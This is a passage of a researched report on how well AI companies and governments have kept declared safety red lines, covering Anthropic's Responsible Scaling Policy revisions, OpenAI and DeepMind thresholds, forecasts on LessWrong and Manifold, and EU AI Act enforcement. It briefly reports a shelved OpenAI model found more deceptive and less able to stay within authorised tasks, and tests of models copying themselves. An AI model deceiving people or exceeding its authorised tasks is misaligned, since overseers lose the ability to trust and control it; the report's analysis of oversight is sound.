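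The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, and the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it got a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Some of the 11 companies with no points for weight security mostly don't develop models. The first seven signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never took the lead might have had no obligations. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments led companies to do anything they would not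 have done otherwise.

A promise made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen companies told governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more signed later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 had signed the promise, at least eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework a year after the deadline. Publishing a document is probably the easiest safety promise for a company to keep, so a success rate of 60% at best is poor.

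Neither count is much evidence of what companies do when they reach a threshold. The White House commitments were mostly promises to carry on certain activities, not tied to any trigger, and a Seoul signatory could keep its word by publishing a framework it never had to apply. New frameworks from companies covered by California's law will also be weaker evidence of promise-keeping, because the law now requires them.

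Outsiders have the same difficulty checking promises in China. Seventeen Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to attack computer systems, but it did not publish the results.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic said in 2023 that its new policy implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. According to Williams and Freund, it later presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

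Anthropic's policy always included an exception. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in that case.

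The October 2024 version also contained the first clear change to a threshold. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. It now made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic said the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify them. That may well have been right, and a company ought to revise its rules as it learns more about a risk. But anyone who predicted in 2023 that this ability would lead to stricter safeguards was forecasting the enforcement of a threshold that Anthropic later removed.

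Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* faced its first real test in May 2025. At the time, the policy allowed the company to release a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that it could.

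Anthropic enforced its safety threshold before it was sure the threshold had been crossed. Governments tend to wait until they are sure, as the Obama administration did after the first sarin attacks in Syria.

Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard only after making it easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it issued version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required it to be able to stop theft of the model weights by sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. The change was public, and protection against such insiders is very difficult, but the timing suggests that the company adjusted the requirement to what it had managed to build.

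### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the model weights, became recommendations. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

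Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

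Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The third reason is feasibility. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that no one could currently achieve the highest level of security.

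Critics focused on whether Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, though he granted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. In a LessWrong discussion of that piece, a critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a longer critical post, raises the question of how much the company had benefited from people relying on those promises.

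Both sides can be right, because the text allowed revision and the people who explained it often did not mention that. Anyone who judged the line's credibility from the full text would have been less surprised than someone who relied on what employees said.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to accept it. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and that the last was the most honest. They had also already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they see a loss, because the promise made it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger serious. They think it would not have the same effect if the company reported that the risk was unacceptable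 but carried on. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises.

The first of these losses is an audience cost, in this case imposed by a company's employees, customers and the public. Governments mostly face such costs after they have made a threat, and they can't easily withdraw the threat before it is tested. Anthropic could withdraw its commitment before the test, though it would lose some trust.

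### What the policy still binds Anthropic to

Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. An outside party must also check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

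Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own protection is weaker than theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

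Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company is confident that it is ahead, or if all its rivals are demonstrably careful. Judging either requires good information about rivals, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. The promise doesn't apply in a close race where some rivals aren't careful, which is the case that worries people most.

Anthropic has also kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.1 followed on 2 April 2026, and by 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

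### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two tests, either of which is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

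Doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A second such year would multiply the gain by nine again, so doubling the rate means about an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to do this.

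In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim with access to the unpublished version of the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

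Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the published part that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

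Anthropic warned investors on 2 November, in the documents for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the listing documents of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not say that any existing model had met the threshold.

Anthropic thus declared a crossing earlier than it had to, which is unusual for anyone who has drawn a red line. The February policy change may explain part of this. If the possibility of a pause under the old policy had discouraged such admissions, the new policy gave the company much less reason to avoid them. Anthropic also had other reasons to be frank, since companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, and METR had published its review five days earlier. One case is not enough to show how much each of these reasons mattered.

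The policy's consequences for meeting the threshold are plans. Anthropic is to pursue ambitious security research, record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had reached the last of these goals on 6 October, ahead of its 1 January 2027 target. On the rest, it told investors in November that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It is too early to say whether Anthropic has enforced its red line.

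### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main purpose was to allow time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

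Press reports differed on what had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training is different from withholding a finished model, so someone scoring a forecast would need to know which one the question covered.

The delay came 20 days after Anthropic declared the threshold met, and its purposes were the ones for which the old policy would have required a pause. That doesn't mean the company kept its 2023 promise, because nothing in the new policy's plans for this threshold required a delay, and neither condition for a mandatory one seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence of a secure lead. Anthropic chose the delay's length and the conditions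 for ending it, and could have chosen not to delay.

Observers can still learn something about a company's resolve from a voluntary delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and if the companies are three months apart, it is half the gap. But the delay is measured against the company's own schedule, so outsiders largely have to trust the company about its length. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

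Amodei also announced a new red line, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The wait is experimental, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he suggested for legislation. Anthropic will presumably judge for itself which models qualify.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, since the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is less flattering, saying that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that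 the company has also set itself a deadline for a policy on the speed of research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

No written threshold required this. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect the same month, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", but version 3.0 removed that listing without explanation. In version 3.1, Anthropic does state that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy doesn't require it.

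The danger was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

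Because the restriction had no threshold, Anthropic had also published no condition for lifting it, and a forecaster could not have predicted its start or end from the policy. A reader who took the written thresholds as a complete list of what would make Anthropic hold back a model would have been wrong within weeks.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is close to the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI's safeguards stay in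 force until it invokes the clause, whereas Anthropic, since its 2026 change, begins with the lower requirement and promises more only in certain conditions.

OpenAI's first important test resembled Anthropic's. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI treated the system as having reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

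OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The reported failure concerned the model's behaviour, not a dangerous ability such as help with weapons. Giving up a planned release is a bigger sacrifice than adding filters. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

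Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds that warn when a model is approaching them. In August 2025 the company found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released the model with additional protections. Google's record on openness was weaker. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later, and a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.

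### Sorting the cases

| Outcome | Case | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Line kept | Anthropic's safeguards against misuse for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The company had not confirmed a crossing |
| Line kept | OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The company had not confirmed a crossing |
| Line kept | Google DeepMind's protections for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | The model reached an alert threshold, not the full one |
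| Line kept after being redefined | Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The change was public and arguably reasonable |
| Line kept after being redefined (provisional) | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, November 2026 | The company has not yet carried out all its plans |
| Line dropped | Anthropic's automatic trigger for self-copying models, October 2024 | The company kept a weaker version as a checkpoint |
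| Line dropped | Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause, February 2026 | The exception had already made it conditional |
| Action taken without a line | Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None; the policy had no cyber threshold |
| Action taken without a line | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal standard applied, so there may have been a line that outsiders could not see |
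| Action taken without a line | Anthropic's delay of its next model, November 2026 | It followed soon after the company declared a threshold met |

The companies kept three of the seven declared lines as first written. All three required extra safeguards against biological or similar weapons. The companies had been preparing these safeguards for some time, and none of the three lines required them to withhold a model. As with tariffs and sanctions, the rate depends on which cases are counted. The companies have a nearly perfect record if the count covers only lines in force when a model reached them.

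The table also focuses heavily on Anthropic, partly because it has published more versions of its policy and more of its reasoning than its rivals. Companies that never made a written promise to pause can't be listed as having dropped one.

The selection effect makes states that declare red lines look less resolute than they are, but it can make AI companies look more resolute than they are. A company can see its models approaching a threshold and rewrite any line it does not want to enforce before they reach it, so the lines that remain will tend to be ones it is willing to keep. To predict whether today's line will hold, a forecaster has to estimate both the chance that the company will leave the wording alone and the chance that it will then obey it.

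## How well did observers foresee what AI companies would do?

Most people who recorded a forecast expected that no leading AI company would pause to keep a safety promise, and so far none has. Far fewer predicted that Anthropic would withdraw its promise before having to keep it. These forecasts come from a few thinly traded prediction markets and several years of argument on LessWrong, a forum where people who designed the companies' safety frameworks post alongside their critics.

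### Bets on a pause

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on LessWrong that the security commitments in the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy had a substantial chance of forcing it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, could not see how, since he regarded the commitments as a checklist that Anthropic could complete and already planned to. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, he asked whether the commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would lead Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models for a month or longer (Habryka, 2023).

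In February 2025 the price was 21%. Only 29 traders had taken part, betting a total of about 2,400 units of play money. Manifold was then offering newcomers 1,000 each.

Habryka and Hubinger were to settle the question together when Anthropic reached ASL-4, the safety level above the ASL-3 safeguards it adopted in 2025, or earlier if neither expected the answer to change. If they disagreed, they would ask five other people in turn. The third was Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite that dropped its promise to pause.

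When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, Habryka said he would treat the new ones as a continuation of the old if they were roughly as strict or stricter on every point. Otherwise, he said, the answer would be No, because the original commitments had not mattered. Anthropic eased its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations in February 2026, so his rule points to No. By April 2026 the price had fallen to about zero.

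The rule makes the earlier price hard to interpret, because a "Yes" required the commitments to survive and then to cause a pause. A trader who saw a 30% chance that they would survive and a 70% chance that they would then cause a pause would have paid 21%, but so would a trader who saw a 70% chance of survival and a 30% chance of a pause after that. The same price could therefore reflect mainly doubt that the commitments would survive or mainly doubt that they would cause a pause.

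In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, partly to secure the model's weights. This doesn't help the traders who bought "Yes", because the delay did not result from the 2023 commitments, which the company had already replaced. Anyone who bought "Yes" because they believed Anthropic would one day slow down over security judged the company fairly well but would still lose the bet. The near-zero price in April 2026 was a good forecast for Habryka's question, but it would have been a bad forecast of whether Anthropic would announce a delay of a month or more for any security reason.

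Traders also had no access to information that Anthropic's staff had. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, the same month as the 21% price, and Drake Thomas, an employee, says many of his colleagues could see early discussion of something like it a month earlier. Even a trader who was sure of the outcome had little reason to correct the price, since buying "No" at 79 would return 100 in play money at an unknown date.

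A second Manifold question copied one on Metaculus and was to settle the same way. A "Yes" required OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, and to cite safety as the reason. In February 2025 the market probability was 4%, with 59 traders. No company made such an announcement in time. Anthropic's delay came eleven months after the deadline and might not have counted anyway, because it covered only the company's next model, not every run above a stated size.

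Another question on the same page was whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause its research on AI capabilities before 2027, and its market probability was 16%. This is hard to reconcile with the 4%. If the chance of a pause at any of three companies was 4% for the rest of 2025, the same rate would give about 8% by the end of 2026, and a pause at OpenAI alone should have been even less likely. The questions were worded differently, so the two probabilities don't strictly contradict each other, but a real-money market would probably have brought them closer together. OpenAI has since shelved the release of one model, which is not a pause in research.

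### How little two outcomes can settle

The 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.002, and the 21% forecast will score 0.04 if it settles as No. Both scores are good, but anyone who always doubts that a company will make a large sacrifice by a given date would earn similar ones.

The outcomes also give little evidence about whether Hubinger or Habryka judged better. Neither gave a number, but if Hubinger's "substantial" chance of a pause meant 40% and Habryka's view amounted to 5%, a year or two without a pause was 60% likely if Hubinger was right and 95% likely if Habryka was. A reader who initially thought each equally likely to be right would now give Habryka about a 61% chance. The second question adds less evidence than an independent case would, because both questions depended on whether the same few companies would stop training in the same period.

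There seems to have been no prediction market on whether Anthropic would pause if its models outgrew its safeguards while the promise was in force. Such a market would have tested the promise directly, but it would now be void because Anthropic withdrew the promise before the condition was met.

### A forecast about ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic left most of the requirements for ASL-4 unwritten and promised to add them later. In Habryka and Greenblatt's *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would set out tests for ASL-4 and reasonably specific safeguards within two years, if no model triggered ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but worried that, in the other 40% of cases, the policy would have persuaded critics to leave Anthropic alone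 and then come to nothing.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, within the two years, so the forecast is probably void. But the company had not confirmed that the model needed them, so someone who thinks ASL-3 was never strictly triggered could still score the forecast. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the policy he was replacing had given little detail about ASL-4, which makes the outcome closer to No and gives the forecast a poor Brier score of 0.36.

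Greenblatt also thought that the risk of an unreliable policy was considerably higher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. Of the three, only Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, although the other two had never made one as plainly. In a later comment on the dialogue, he wished he had said that AI companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally and that the hope for voluntary policies lay in building consensus and prompting companies to develop safeguards.

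### The argument over if-then commitments

Not all supporters of if-then commitments predicted that companies would keep them. METR originally proposed such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a first step, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that Anthropic's policy raised the probability of a pause if the company could not build its protections quickly enough, but he did not think it could replace regulation. Hubinger was more enthusiastic, and in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) he described the policies as the concrete proposal that campaigners for a pause lacked.

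LessWrong's readers seem to have found the supporters more persuasive at the time. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index page edited by elifland (2023), lists posts by Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger with 220, 200 and 164 points. It also lists a critical post by simeon_c with 123 points and a dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt with 99. Readers also vote for clear writing and well-known authors, so the scores are only weak evidence of what they believed.

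Habryka's main objection was that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, he cited a 2023 exchange in which Hubinger had told a critic that the policy's conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a different complaint, that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause. He said that it did, and that he had not claimed the text would never change. He added that people should now put less weight on the case for such policies, because that case had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. Habryka compared this defence to a website operator assuring a worried user that it will never share private messages, changing its privacy policy a week later and sharing them, then insisting that it had only been describing the policy at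 the time.

Hubinger's distinction is fair as a reading of the text, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted to know what Anthropic would do. The person he was answering had asked when the company would "actually" pause. The Manifold question he helped set up was also about the company's conduct and had no exception for a change of policy.

Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he had never counted a voluntary pause among the main goals, and that the 2023 proposal had included an escape clause for a company whose rivals rushed ahead. He had failed to foresee that people would come to treat Anthropic's policy as a hard unilateral commitment that was very difficult to revise. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky himself had been consistent, and directed his complaint at other Anthropic employees.

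By then the two men mostly agreed about what companies would do. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. They disagreed about how to respond. Karnofsky wanted companies to set ambitious but achievable goals and publish regular reports on risk. Habryka wanted advocates to stop working on conditional promises and press for rules that would slow AI development immediately. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for such rules. That dispute is about governments, so the absence of a corporate pause doesn't settle it.

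Karnofsky also predicted that, in the political climate of February 2026, a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and over-alarmist, and would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit. The November delay is a weak test of this, because six weeks is short and the climate may have changed. Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, so its investors, at least, were not alarmed.

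### Who saw it coming?

After Anthropic dropped the promise, people disagreed about whether anyone should have been surprised. The LessWrong user aysja doubted that most people would have predicted it, and pointed out that some had made career decisions relying on the promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. Others said the outcome had been obvious from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he never had the faintest confidence in the policy.

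One reader went looking for a place where Yudkowsky had predicted this in writing and found none. Another participant recalled him making such predictions clearly at a 2024 conference, in front of more than 30 people. The first reader was willing to believe it, but objected that a memory from two years earlier does not preserve the exact claim, the speaker's confidence or the other predictions made in the same conversation. (The same reader gave more credit to Mikhail Samin, who had published a post calling Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025, three months before the change.)

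People remember the predictions that came true, and a critic who expects every company to break every promise will eventually be right about one of them. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had almost always reneged on promises to do something expensive for safety later. Someone who expected this at every declared threshold would have been wrong in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI switched on the safeguards they had promised against biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have built such strong protections without its policy.

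Habryka's claim to foresight is more specific. He says he repeatedly told people, online and at events, to assume that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirement before it had to meet it, and that no company could protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. This is close to what happened, and Karnofsky now agrees that Anthropic could not have met such a standard in time without a pause, possibly of years. But most of these warnings were spoken, and he described them after the fact.

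Habryka's 2023 prediction was less exact. In the dialogue with Greenblatt, he expected companies to avoid real commitments because these would be hard to go back on. But Anthropic's staff came to understand its policy as requiring security that was out of reach, and the company withdrew it. Habryka was right that the policy would not cause a pause, but wrong about part of the reason.

Other sceptics wrote before the change. A LessWrong post written while OpenAI's framework was still in beta argued that Anthropic's policy did not strictly require a pause, and the writer did not expect one. In a 2025 discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, one participant said that a recent revision seemed to confirm the cynical view that companies rewrite their policies to avoid triggering measures they don't want. Another mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, but thought that Anthropic's employees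 were sincere about it. By then Anthropic had rewritten parts of its policy, so these participants had more evidence than anyone did in 2023.

Admissions of error are better evidence than claims of foresight, because people gain less from admitting error. One of Habryka's former opponents wrote that Habryka's view of these policies had "aged better than mine", while still disagreeing with much of what Habryka concluded from it. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, conceded that he and others at the company had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

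Sceptics have said less about sacrifices that companies make without having promised them. One critic of version 3.0 did anticipate such sacrifices in April 2026. He had more hope that a company would take a stand on the spot than that it would keep a promise to take one later. He also committed to saying publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Whether six weeks is long enough is a matter of opinion, because he did not specify a length.

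### What AI researchers thought of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether AI crossing any particular limits should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 thought automated AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

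Even supporters of red lines saw three difficulties. A threshold precise enough to measure, such as a benchmark score, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it stands for. One company researcher said that checking whether companies comply would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought that enforcement would need authoritarian levels of control. Timing is also difficult, because a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is useless.

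Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates the first difficulty, because nobody would argue that the danger changes much between the 1.97-fold speed-up METR calculated and the twofold speed-up named in the policy. Karnofsky reached a similar view about timing, and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

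Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Anthropic moved in the same direction five months later, when version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with regular risk reports. But the interviewees were saying what they thought would work, not predicting what companies would do.

The interviewees' split over red lines also can't show how common each view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal recommendations and professional contacts. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI model sorted the interviewees' positions into categories.

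The interviews contained one forecast about companies' conduct. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, 10 expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for their own use, and four expected companies to release them to the public. The first group thought that releasing such models would help rivals and use up scarce computing power. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that holding a model back is expensive for companies that must keep showing investors revenue growth.

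Both groups could claim some support from Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model over fears of hacking, not to protect a research advantage, and released a model of the same class two months later. The interviewers had not asked how long a company would hold a model back.

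## Have governments enforced the limits they set on AI?

Governments have made little use of their new AI laws so far. The European Commission gained the power to punish developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined anyone. The clearest case of a government enforcing a declared consequence against an AI company began in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped two restrictions on military use of its models within three days. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out the threat. Courts have since blocked part of the punishment and upheld part of it.

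### How a legal limit differs from a threat

A leader who makes a threat can often decide alone, within hours, whether to carry it out. To enforce a law, a named agency has to establish that someone broke a rule, and it can then impose only the penalties that legislators allowed.

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example. The European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose a much smaller fine, accept a correction or never open a case.

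The chance of a fine therefore depends on several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a company breaks a rule, a 40% chance that the regulator then opens a case, a 60% chance that it finds against the company and a 50% chance that the fine comes before the forecast's deadline. The chance of a fine by then is only 6%. A forecaster can therefore give a low probability while thinking the regulator is quite willing to punish. For the same reason, a few months without a fine are only weak evidence about the regulator's willingness.

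What counts as a breach can also be unclear. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act, have to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define that term and experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

### The EU's AI Act

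The Act's rules take effect in stages, and legislators have changed some of the dates:

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain AI practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| First duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
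| Rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, also postponed |

As of early December 2026, the Commission seems to have opened no formal case against a model developer under the Act. The Commission itself also had no power to act against the practices banned in February 2025 until August 2026. Enforcement is split among several bodies, and a national regulator could have acted without attracting much notice.

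The Commission has been readier to use the older Digital Services Act than the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the older law, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material linked to the company's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A forecaster who expected the EU to act against an AI product in 2026 would have been right, but apparently wrong to expect a case under the AI Act.

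The EU changed its limit before anyone could test it when it postponed the high-risk rules, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a legal blog post, still gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Commission proposed a delay three months later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while legislators were negotiating the proposal, described a delay that could last until December 2027 if technical standards were not ready. The final version set the starting date at December 2027.

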